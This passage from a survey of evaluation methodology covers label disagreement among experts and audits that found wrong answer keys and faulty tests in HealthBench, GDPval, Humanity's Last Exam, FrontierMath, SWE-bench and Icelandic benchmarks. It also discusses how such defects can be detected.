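How a builder asks the question also affects the labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge a language model's responses to 720 prompts. The data came from a set used for training models, but benchmarks that grade open-ended responses need the same kind of judgement. The students rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared two responses side by side, chose the better one and noted whether it was a little or much better. The same two people judged each item in both formats.

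Overall agreement was about the same in both formats, with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But when Dsouza and Kovatchev converted each person's ratings into preferences, they matched that person's direct comparisons only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format, and reversals made up about 12% of cases. Only about a quarter of the items that caused serious disagreement among people in one format also did so in the other.

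Part of this change may have nothing to do with the format, because people's judgments vary from one week to the next. Nobody judged the same items twice in the same format, so it is hard to say how much of the 40% mismatch comes from this inconsistency. Either way, a builder can't assume that two formats produce the same key just because they produce the same kappa.

Replacing people with models changed the labels more. Dsouza and Kovatchev counted whichever response was more predictable under a model as that model's preference. Pairs of models had a kappa of at least 0.75, well above the figure for people, but they agreed only moderately with the human labels, and the items they disagreed on were almost entirely different from those that people disagreed on. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, so current ones would probably match people better. A panel of models may still agree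 mainly because the models are similar.

### Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench

For open-ended responses, experts decide both what a good response contains and whether a particular response contains it. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how models handle conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation.

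*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion describes one thing a response should or shouldn't do and is worth between −10 and 10 points. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the total for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total. If a rubric has criteria worth 10, 5 and 5 points and a response clearly meets the two smaller ones, two graders who disagree about the largest will give it scores of 50% and 100%.

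The weights are therefore part of the answer key. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, objects that physicians set HealthBench's weights without a transparent reason for ranking one point above another. Its own criteria come from medical guidelines, so they are easier to trace but less useful where the guidelines don't cover the patient's situation.

HealthBench's builders also had physicians grade model responses against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Each case was one response graded against one criterion, usually by two physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of grades were "met", two physicians who assigned "met" at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so the observed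 disagreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36.

Weighting the physicians differently would probably not help much. Differences in their strictness explained just 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation to individual cases and treat it as a kind of noise, but this share also includes real differences between good and bad responses, because their statistical model had no separate term for the case.

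Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was unclear. They disagreed on only 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Physicians can agree that a response should admit uncertainty, but if they have to guess whether a patient is pregnant, they may guess differently. Writers can prevent some of this disagreement by adding the missing facts, although these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

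HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its automatic grader and measures the grader's agreement with physicians by macro-F1. This averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the more common grade doesn't dominate. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 graded responses. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation, so the grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves.

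### Experts comparing work in GDPval

GDPval, also from OpenAI, tests models on professional tasks such as legal documents and sales forecasts. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each with a finished piece of work to compare the models' work against. At least three people reviewed every task. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The comparisons weren't completely blind, because experts may have recognised a model's style and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

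An expert's verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them, so a win and a tie have an agreement of 0.5. Agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and an automatic grader built on GPT-5.

Two people who picked winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so the five-point gap is larger than it looks. Agreement between experts is about 42% of the way from that level to perfect agreement, and the automatic grader's is about 31%. These figures overstate agreement beyond chance, because chance agreement is higher when one side usually wins. GPT-4o beat the human's work only 12.5% of the time, so two experts voting independently at that rate would agree on about 78% of its comparisons, even if they judged different qualities. This may partly explain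 why agreement was highest for the weakest models.

The automatic grader agreed less with experts when grading responses from OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own responses. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those requiring internet access.

Experts agree much more when the question is narrower. *MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, applied GDPval's agreement measure to pass-or-fail criteria. People agreed with each other 99.8% of the time and with the automatic grader 96.2% of the time (kappa = 0.91).

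Experts who agree more when grading with a detailed rubric don't necessarily have a clearer idea of good work, because the rubric settles most of the difficult questions before grading starts. They may still disagree about what the rubric should contain. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators independently wrote rubrics for the same questions. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, with an average difference of 3.6 between two people's rubrics. When people graded the same work, only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

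### How expert agreement limits a score

If one expert's judgments are the answer key, another equally good expert will not score 100%. On the HealthBench cases, a second physician would match the first about 77.5% of the time. A model that also matches 77.5% may be as good as a physician at this task. A model that matches 85% isn't necessarily better than a physician, because it may have learned the first physician's habits.

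An automatic grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, without having better judgement. Suppose, on each item, 70% of experts would give one verdict and 30% the other. Two random experts would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a grader that always gives the more popular verdict would agree with a random expert 70% of the time.

Disagreement between experts also affects the win rates in GDPval. If each comparison has a right verdict, experts make errors independently, and ties are rare, then an agreement rate of 70.8% implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. A model that actually produces the better work on 60% of tasks would then appear to win 56% (0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.18), and one that does so on 40% of tasks would appear to win 44%. Both models would seem closer to parity with humans than they are, and adding more tasks wouldn't correct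 this.

This correction makes sense only if each comparison has a right verdict that experts sometimes miss. If one lawyer values brevity and another completeness, both may be judging correctly by their own standards. The observed 56% is then the share of comparisons in which an expert prefers the model's work, and it needs no correction.

### One answer or many

Machine learning researchers have commonly treated disagreement as noise, and the evidence partly supports them. The annotators in *VariErr NLI* rejected about one in nine of their own explanations, and the vote on the woman with headphones changed from 3-2 for entailment to 93-7 for neutral. A builder who kept every original label as a valid perspective would have kept these mistakes too. A single answer key is also cheaper and easier to interpret. At the rate Nie and colleagues paid, 100 labels for one item cost up to $5, excluding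 the cost of screening workers.

Others argue that a single key erases real differences between people. For tasks such as recognising emotions, Chochlakis and colleagues call a label reasonable if someone who would choose differently can still accept the reasoning behind it. To test labels for this, they showed language models a text with its label, asked them to label it again, and counted a failure to repeat the label as a rejection. Models failed to repeat labels combined from several annotators more often than individual annotators' labels. This is indirect evidence, since models have their own biases about emotion, but voting can produce a combination that nobody chose. If three people label a message "anger and sadness", "sadness and fear" and "fear and anger", a majority vote on each emotion selects all three emotions.

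A single answer key is easiest to justify where someone can prove or check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and questions of fact. Disagreement on such questions is a reason to check the key for errors and the question for ambiguity, and people's arguments matter more than how many are on each side. Keeping the distribution of labels makes most sense for offensiveness, emotion and taste, where the benchmark is meant to measure people's reactions. But the distribution describes only the people who were asked, and four linguists or 33 computer science students don't represent the public.

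Everyday inference, medical advice and professional work fall between questions with one right answer and matters of opinion. Some disagreements between labellers disappear once the question's writer adds a missing condition. Whether a reclaimed slur is harmful, for example, can depend on whether the speaker belongs to the group it refers to. Other disagreements may remain. In a medical rubric, a builder can use a single answer key for whether a response mentions the maximum dose, but should keep every physician's grade for whether it is reassuring enough, since that may have no single answer. Reporting separate scores for cases where the experts agreed and cases where they disagreed would also help readers tell a model's mistakes from a choice between two defensible opinions.

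## Audits of finished benchmarks

An audit begins after a benchmark's release, when the answer key is settled and people are already quoting scores. Two careful teams can get very different error rates from the same benchmark, depending on whether they count a question as an error after one expert objects or only after two, and whether they draw questions at random or start with those that models get wrong.

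### Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse builds AI agents that search the scientific literature. When it tried one on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), some of the questions looked odd, so it used its agent and a group of experts to compare the answer key with published research. The resulting audit, "About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong" (July 2025), found that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only questions in those subjects, plus or minus 3.7 points.

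One disputed question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson (element 118). The auditors object that people have made only five atoms of it and have never measured its properties. Calculations predict that it would be a solid, and some chemists think it would be too reactive to count as noble. Published lists of the noble gases on Earth, including one from 2002, leave it out.

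The contributor could reply that oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table, that physicists first made it in 2002, and that atoms in a laboratory on Earth are terrestrial matter. On that reading the key is right, though the question is closer to a riddle than to research chemistry. A reviewer will reject the question if the standard is whether the literature contradicts the key, but may keep it if the standard is whether anyone could reasonably defend the key.

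Another question asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine stays usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment, and the answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as allowing an hour for vials but not for ampules, whose contents the pharmacist should use immediately. The auditors suspect that the mistake comes from a misleading slide in an online presentation, which AI research tools also tend to pick up. If so, a tool that repeats the slide's error scores higher on this question than one that reads the standard carefully.

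Phan and colleagues, who built HLE, audited it in two rounds, each on a sample of 200 questions, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. In response to FutureHouse, they also reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of about 18%. They add that this rate would have been 25% if a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, a rule they describe as close to FutureHouse's.

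A small example shows why the counting rule matters. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's questions are defective and three experts check every question independently. Each expert objects to 70% of the defective questions and mistakenly objects to 5% of the sound ones.

| Rule for counting a question | Defective questions counted | Sound questions counted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one expert objects | 97% | 14% | 31% |
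| At least two experts object | 78% | 1% | 16% |

The same expert opinions would give a defect rate of 31% under the looser rule and 16% under the stricter one. Neither rate is accurate, because the looser rule counts many sound questions as defective and the stricter one misses about a fifth of the defects.

The two teams' results are therefore closer than they look. Counting single objections narrows the gap from 11 percentage points to 4, which leaves the builders' figure just outside FutureHouse's margin of error. The two checks also covered somewhat different questions, and FutureHouse's agent may have found contrary evidence that an expert without it would have missed.

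### Repairing HLE

In *HLE-Verified*, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba went further and checked all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each problem, answer and worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the answer key. Internal experts then weighed this evidence and passed a question unchanged only if they saw no fault in the problem or the answer and no serious risk of ambiguity.

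Of the questions reviewed, 668 (27%) passed. For failed questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and the internal experts chose among the corrections or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions (46%). The team labelled the other 689 (28%) uncertain.

The defective share of HLE may be lower than 73%, because "uncertain" often means that the auditors lacked the expertise or evidence to decide. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and marked doubtful questions from other fields uncertain. The 1,143 revisions also include questions in which only the worked solution was wrong. Those errors matter to someone studying the reasoning but don't affect scores, because graders use only the problem and the answer.

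The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions had errors that did matter. The team reports each model's gain on the full text-only set and its gain on the questions whose problem or answer had changed. If scores on all the other questions stayed the same, then

overall gain = share of questions changed × gain on those questions

GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the changed questions, so changed questions make up about 26% of the text-only set. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore seem to have needed a correction that could affect a score.

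The results for biology and medicine also look consistent with FutureHouse's. Among the questions in this field that didn't pass the first stage, 38% had a wrong answer. If the field's questions passed at the average rate, about 28% of all its answers were wrong, close to FutureHouse's 29%. The field's pass rate may have differed from the average, so the close match could be partly luck.

Some of the corrections are debatable. One question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft the text. The main model accepts each drafted word or word fragment with a probability that depends on how likely it is under each model. The question is what share of the draft the main model should accept if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was less than 100%, because the computer may do the arithmetic slightly differently in the two roles.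 The auditors changed this to exactly 100%, which is correct for the algorithm in theory. But the original answer could be right for a real computer, so the fault may lie as much in the question, which didn't specify theory or practice, as in the original answer.

The repairs raised every model's score without changing the order:

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
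|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The repaired questions were easier than the rest, especially for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of them correctly, compared with 29% of the full revised set. One would expect this from model screening, which lets easy questions through if their answer keys are wrong.

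Other explanations are possible. Models helped the auditors find and repair faults, so the new answers may tend to match the answers models give. The full set still contains the uncertain questions, and some of those probably have wrong answer keys that lower scores.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems can take a specialist days to solve, so checking them properly takes a lot of expert time. After a second review of a random subsample, the builders estimated that about 5% of the problems had errors, but by June 2026 Epoch AI had found errors in 42%.

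Bad luck in sampling can't explain this difference. Besiroglu and colleagues don't state the subsample's size in their announcement, but the smallest sample that gives an error rate of exactly 1 in 20 is 20 problems with one error. The 95% confidence interval for that result would run from about 0.1% to 25%. If the reviewers could have recognised errors in 42% of the problems, they would have had about a 1 in 3,500 chance of finding at most one in a sample of 20. A larger sample would make that chance even smaller. Either the second reviewers missed most of the errors, or the later audit counted as errors things they would have accepted.

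Epoch AI's estimates stayed low for some time:

| Date | Basis | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second reviews of a random subsample | about 5% |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's account of its estimate at the original release | 7% |
| October 2025 | Known errors that Epoch AI had not yet corrected | 2% |
| May 2026 | Flags from an AI-assisted review | about a third |
| June 2026 | Problems corrected or removed | 42% |

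Until 2026, Epoch AI collected errors as it found them and corrected them from time to time. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a few of these corrections from January 2026. Tier 4 is the set of 50 hardest problems. One problem had a faulty grader, and after Epoch AI fixed it, five versions of OpenAI's models turned out to have answered correctly. Each gained about 2 points, because Tier 4 has only 48 private problems. Another problem was stated incorrectly. Epoch AI corrected the statement and reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved it.

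A similar error had survived in one of the few public problems, so publishing a problem evidently doesn't guarantee that somebody will check it. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but the grader marked them wrong because the statement wasn't the one its author had intended.

The systematic review came later that year. According to a notice dated 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and most of the flags were probably valid. People then reviewed the problems thoroughly, and that share rose.

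Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The hardest problems, in Tier 4, were no more likely to be faulty than those in the lower tiers, but their faults were harder to repair. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with 5 of the 128 faulty problems in the lower tiers.

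Better models probably made the later audit possible. In 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems, so an auditor could learn almost nothing from a model's disagreement with the answer key. Suppose that 42% of the problems are faulty and the model never matches a faulty key. If it solves 2% of the sound problems, about 42% of its failures are on faulty ones, almost the same share as in a random sample. If it solves 88% of the sound problems, 86% of its failures are on faulty ones. The same arithmetic applies to model screening, where it leads builders to keep faulty problems unknowingly, but it helps an auditor who is looking for those problems.

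### What the FrontierMath errors did to scores

Before the audit, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled many runs of many models on the private problems in Tiers 1–3 to estimate how much of the benchmark models could solve. The models solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. Extrapolating from these runs, Epoch AI estimated that repeated attempts would solve at most 70%. Of the remaining 30%, it attributed 10 percentage points to errors, a deliberately cautious figure, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the day.

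The later audit undermines the last step. If 43% of the problems in these tiers were faulty, few of the 30% that seemed out of reach may have been sound. The share of sound problems, 57%, equals the share that models had solved. This is probably a coincidence, since models may have matched the answer keys to some faulty problems, and some sound problems must have been too hard for them. But the case shows how a benchmark with bad answer keys can appear to reveal a limit on what models can do.

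Epoch AI also drew ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, without success. This suggested that more attempts wouldn't help, but it couldn't show whether the problems were too difficult or their answer keys were wrong, because a model could fail all 132 attempts in either case.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected set, but their rankings were similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the leading model, reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency blog post, reports that the Tier 4 score of one model, GPT-5.5 in a high-effort mode, rose from about 35% to 72.5%.

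That increase is surprisingly large. A score of 35% on the original 48 private problems is about 17 correct answers, and 72.5% on the 41 that should remain is about 30. The model would have gained about 13 correct answers, even though Epoch AI had corrected only 12 problems in the tier. So either it solved nearly every corrected problem, or it also did better on some that hadn't changed, because of chance or different settings. Comparing the scores on just the unchanged problems would show which.

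### SWE-bench Verified

Software benchmarks grade a model's code with tests instead of an answer key. Each task in SWE-bench comes from a real bug fix in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the original bug report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its own fix must pass all the tests, some of which check that the bug is gone and others that nothing else has broken.

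The first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, had many tasks that no one could reasonably pass, so OpenAI asked experienced engineers to look for tests that were too specific, descriptions that were too vague, and tests that failed because of the computer's setup. Each of 1,699 tasks went to three engineers, who reviewed it independently. In August 2024, OpenAI released 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

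Eighteen months later, OpenAI audited its own selection and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The auditors took the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

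That percentage covers only the tasks a strong model had trouble with. The 82 defective tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and this is a minimum because the auditors did not check the other 362. Since o3 regularly passed those, few of them can have tests that reject every correct fix, but some may have tests that accept wrong ones. If a tenth of the 362 did, the benchmark would have 118 defective tasks, or about 24%.

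In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, solutions could pass the tests only if they were written in a particular way. One task is to add support for type hints (labels for the kind of value a variable holds) to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. If a programmer solves the problem but gives the function another name, the tests stop with an error before checking the solution.

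In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. In one of them, the real repair fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

The three engineers who first reviewed each task had to imagine which correct solutions the tests might reject. This was difficult because the only solution they had was the original programmer's, which passes. By 2026, auditors could examine many attempts by capable models, and it is much easier to recognise a correct attempt that fails than to imagine one.

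Faulty tests can also reward a model for having seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added an option with that name around the relevant release. An equally good programmer who didn't know this would probably have failed.

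OpenAI tested for such memorization more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 saw the answers and could vary its questions over 15 turns, so this shows what the models could recall under targeted questioning, not how often they relied on it in an ordinary test.

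The best published score at the time was 80.9%. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best model would have been close to that limit. But a model that passes some of the faulty tasks from memory could reach 80.9% while failing many sound ones. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but they also come from the history of existing software. On its 731 public tasks, the best model score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

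An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and the team looked further into cases where the engineers disagreed or were unsure.

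| | Tasks | Share of the 286 flagged | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 100% | 39.1% |
| Broken, according to agents and a researcher | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| Broken, according to the engineers | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |

The engineers and the agents agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. No flagged task had "not broken" as the engineers' most common label, so the engineers seem to have rarely disagreed with the agents that a task was broken. They mostly found additional faults. The two groups differed most over tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

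Part of the gap may come from what each group could see. The agents could explore the whole project and run its code, so they could tell when nearby code settled something the description left open. The engineers formed their first opinion from only the description, the tests and the original fix, so they may have thought a requirement was missing when the project's conventions made it obvious.

The engineers also knew that they were reviewing suspect tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault. Mixing in some tasks that the filter had passed would have shown how often the engineers objected to those and how many faulty tasks the filter had missed. Without such a check, both percentages leave out any faults among the other 445 tasks.

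OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Its own models are evaluated on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in finding tests that are too strict. But it also reported tests that were too lenient, and its earlier audit had found that its own models had memorized some of the answers.

A model can pass a broken task. The best model's score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. The model therefore passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault, perhaps by guessing the hidden requirement or remembering it.

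### Icelandic benchmarks with and without human checks

Each of these audits covers a benchmark that people had already reviewed. When a language has few speakers, the people building a benchmark in it may not be able to read the language. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir et al., 2026) audited 12 Icelandic benchmarks with very different amounts of human writing, translation and checking.

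The researchers drew 250 random items from each large set and 10% of each smaller one. Three of them, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each sampled item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. A flawed item has errors of spelling, grammar or vocabulary. A severely flawed one has a wrong answer, a very poor translation or some other fault that could affect the result. The table shows six of the benchmarks and the agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

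| Benchmark | How the Icelandic version came about | Items checked | Result | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 250 | None valid | 0.22 |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 28 | Under 10% valid | 0.31 |
| ARC, EuroEval version | Machine translation | 112 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed | 0.39 |
| ARC, Miðeind version | Machine translation with Icelandic names | 112 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed | 0.61 |
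| MultiWikiQA | Questions written by a model, not corrected by people | 250 | Under half valid | 0.71 |
| WinoGrande | Translated and adapted by people | 109 | None severely flawed | 0.54 |

Alpha was lowest for HellaSwag, where the result was clearest. All three annotators agreed that none of the 250 items was valid, and disagreed only about whether each was flawed or severely flawed. Like kappa, alpha can be low when most ratings fall into one category, as they did here.

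Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, and EuroEval, a project that ranks models in many European languages, both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate ARC, a set of American school science questions. Miðeind's translation was much better. Teams using the same model may therefore get very different results depending on their instructions and settings.

Miðeind's version still has errors that any Icelandic reader would notice. It replaces most names with Icelandic ones. In a question about the man who invented a way to reduce bacteria in milk, Louis Pasteur became "Louis Guðmundsson", which removed the clue that his surname gave to the process. One question in EuroEval's published version consists only of the Icelandic word for "gases", repeated 399 times.

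The most direct evidence of what human checking adds comes from comparing IcelandicQA and MultiWikiQA, two sets of model-written questions about Wikipedia articles. People verified and corrected the IcelandicQA questions, and Ingimundarson and colleagues found them much better than those in MultiWikiQA, though not free of errors. This supports human checking, but different models wrote the two sets, so some of the difference in quality may have existed before the checking.

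Some benchmarks with human involvement also did badly. Belebele is a reading test in many languages, and according to its paper, fluent experts translated it without machine translation. In the Icelandic version, however, a list of places includes *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of the country Turkey, which is the correct answer to the question. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that a translator used machine translation anyway.

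Other faults came from using good Icelandic text for the wrong purpose. ScaLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Its correct sentences come mostly from transcripts of parliamentary speeches, and a program makes the incorrect ones by deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words. Some of the altered sentences are still grammatical. Some of the sentences labelled correct contain the note "Speaker rings" mid-sentence, where the speaker of the house rang a bell. The builders had checked a random sample of the altered sentences, but only in Danish.

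The annotators often knew which items a machine had produced, and they had set out to study flawed benchmarks, so they may have judged those items more harshly. A blind comparison would be stronger, although annotators would often recognize bad machine translation anyway. Ingimundarson and colleagues also left out two datasets that some of them had helped to create and didn't test whether the flaws changed model rankings.

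### Finding the cause of a defect

Auditors can sometimes trace a fault to its source. Comparing the translation of ARC with the English original shows that the translation changed Pasteur to Guðmundsson. For the SWE-bench task with three repairs but one description, the project's public history shows that the builders took the description from only one of the three reports.

Identifying which step caused a benchmark's overall error rate is much harder. FutureHouse blamed HLE's errors on its incentives, citing the requirement that models fail the questions and the five-minute limit on checking solutions. That is plausible, but the audit covered only the questions that HLE's organisers released, and very different processes could have produced the same set.

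Two benchmarks with the same share of defective questions can need different fixes. Suppose that contributors made mistakes in only 5% of their drafts, and that screening kept all the flawed ones. At HLE's survival rate, this would raise the defective share to about 27%, as calculated earlier. The share would also be 27% if contributors made mistakes in 27% of their drafts and screening removed sound and defective questions at the same rate. If the expert reviewers then missed the defects, an auditor would find 27% in both cases. The organisers should check the keys again after screening in the first case, but they need more careful contributors in the second.

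In the first case, almost none of the questions that the models answered correctly and the organisers threw away would be defective, and in the second about 27% would be. If the organisers kept these questions, an auditor could check a random sample to find out which case applies.

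## How well the quality checks detect bad instances

Every audit relies on a check that separates bad instances from good ones, and precision and recall measure how well that check works. Precision is the share of flagged instances that are defective. Recall is the share of defective instances that the check flags. If a check flags 50 hotel questions and 40 of them have wrong answer keys, its precision is 80%. If the whole set has 200 wrong keys, its recall is only 20%.

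A team can measure a check's precision by having experts examine the instances it flags. Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing which defects the check missed. The best evidence comes from running a check on instances whose defects people had already found by other means.

### Experts who answer before seeing the key

An expert who answers a question without seeing the key can't be swayed by it. GPQA's builders had experts do this for every question, but most teams have the resources to do it only for a sample. For *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had models write 1,854 multiple-choice questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. One expert in each field solved a sample of the questions, compared the answers with the keys, and then read the reasoning behind the keys.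 The 290 sampled questions took 118 hours, or about 24 minutes each, so the whole set would have taken about 750 hours at that rate.

Part of the sample was a random 10% of the questions. The rest came from questions where the answer from at least one of two strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, didn't match the answer key, since a strong model's answer often won't match a key that is wrong.

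| Field | Wrong keys, random sample | Wrong keys, questions a strong model failed | Best model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 of 100 | 1 of 15 | 28% |
| Corporate finance | 0 of 80 | 0 of 47 | 32% |
| Personal finance | 0 of 22 | 1 of 26 | 50% |
| Total | 3 of 202 (1.5%) | 2 of 88 (2.3%) | |

The two totals are too close to tell apart, since one fewer wrong key in the second sample would have put its rate below the first. The screening formula suggests why selecting questions the models failed helped so little. Even the best model failed half of the personal finance questions, so selecting its failures could at most have doubled the share of wrong keys there. The same two models had also written and checked the questions, so a wrong key that both accepted as correct would rarely have reached the second sample.

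Small random samples can miss fairly common errors. If a sample of 22 questions contains no wrong answer keys, up to 13% of the keys in the full benchmark could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. An expert who only solves the questions will also not notice when a grader rejects correct responses.

### A second reviewer

Experts often disagree when they work alone. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two of the study's authors judged 222 pairs of a short text and its source without seeing the existing labels. They had to decide whether the text was consistent with the source, for example whether a summary added something that the article doesn't contain. They agreed on 75.7% of the pairs (kappa 0.49). After discussing their disagreements, they agreed on 93.2% (kappa 0.85).

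The discussion therefore settled about 39 of 54 disagreements. Some were probably slips that one expert noticed once the other pointed them out. But one expert may also have persuaded the other, so the higher kappa after discussion doesn't measure agreement between two independent people. A builder who reports only that kappa makes the task look clearer than it is.

A second opinion also helps little if the person giving it can't do the task. Nahum and colleagues gave 400 of the pairs to Mechanical Turk workers, three per pair, and set few requirements for taking part. Agreement among the workers was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.07.

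Even careful reviewers miss obvious mistakes if they read a question without working through it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put its questions through several stages of review, but one answer option still read "thirty percent (10%)". The builders noticed it only when they looked at the questions that were hardest for their 15 models.

### Models that disagree with the key

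A cheaper way to find questions that may be mislabelled is to have models answer every question and have experts review those where the models disagree with the answer key. Nahum and colleagues used four models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, with four prompts each, and averaged the probabilities they gave each label. In one case, the source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text was "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset labelled the text inconsistent with the source. The models gave "consistent" an average probability of 98%, and the experts agreed with them.

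Across four datasets, the models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, and the experts found 6.2% to 21.2% of the labels wrong. So fewer than half of the disagreements were label errors, and the rest were mostly mistakes by the models. Precision rose with the models' confidence, and when they were more than 95% confident in a different label, over two-thirds of the existing labels were wrong.

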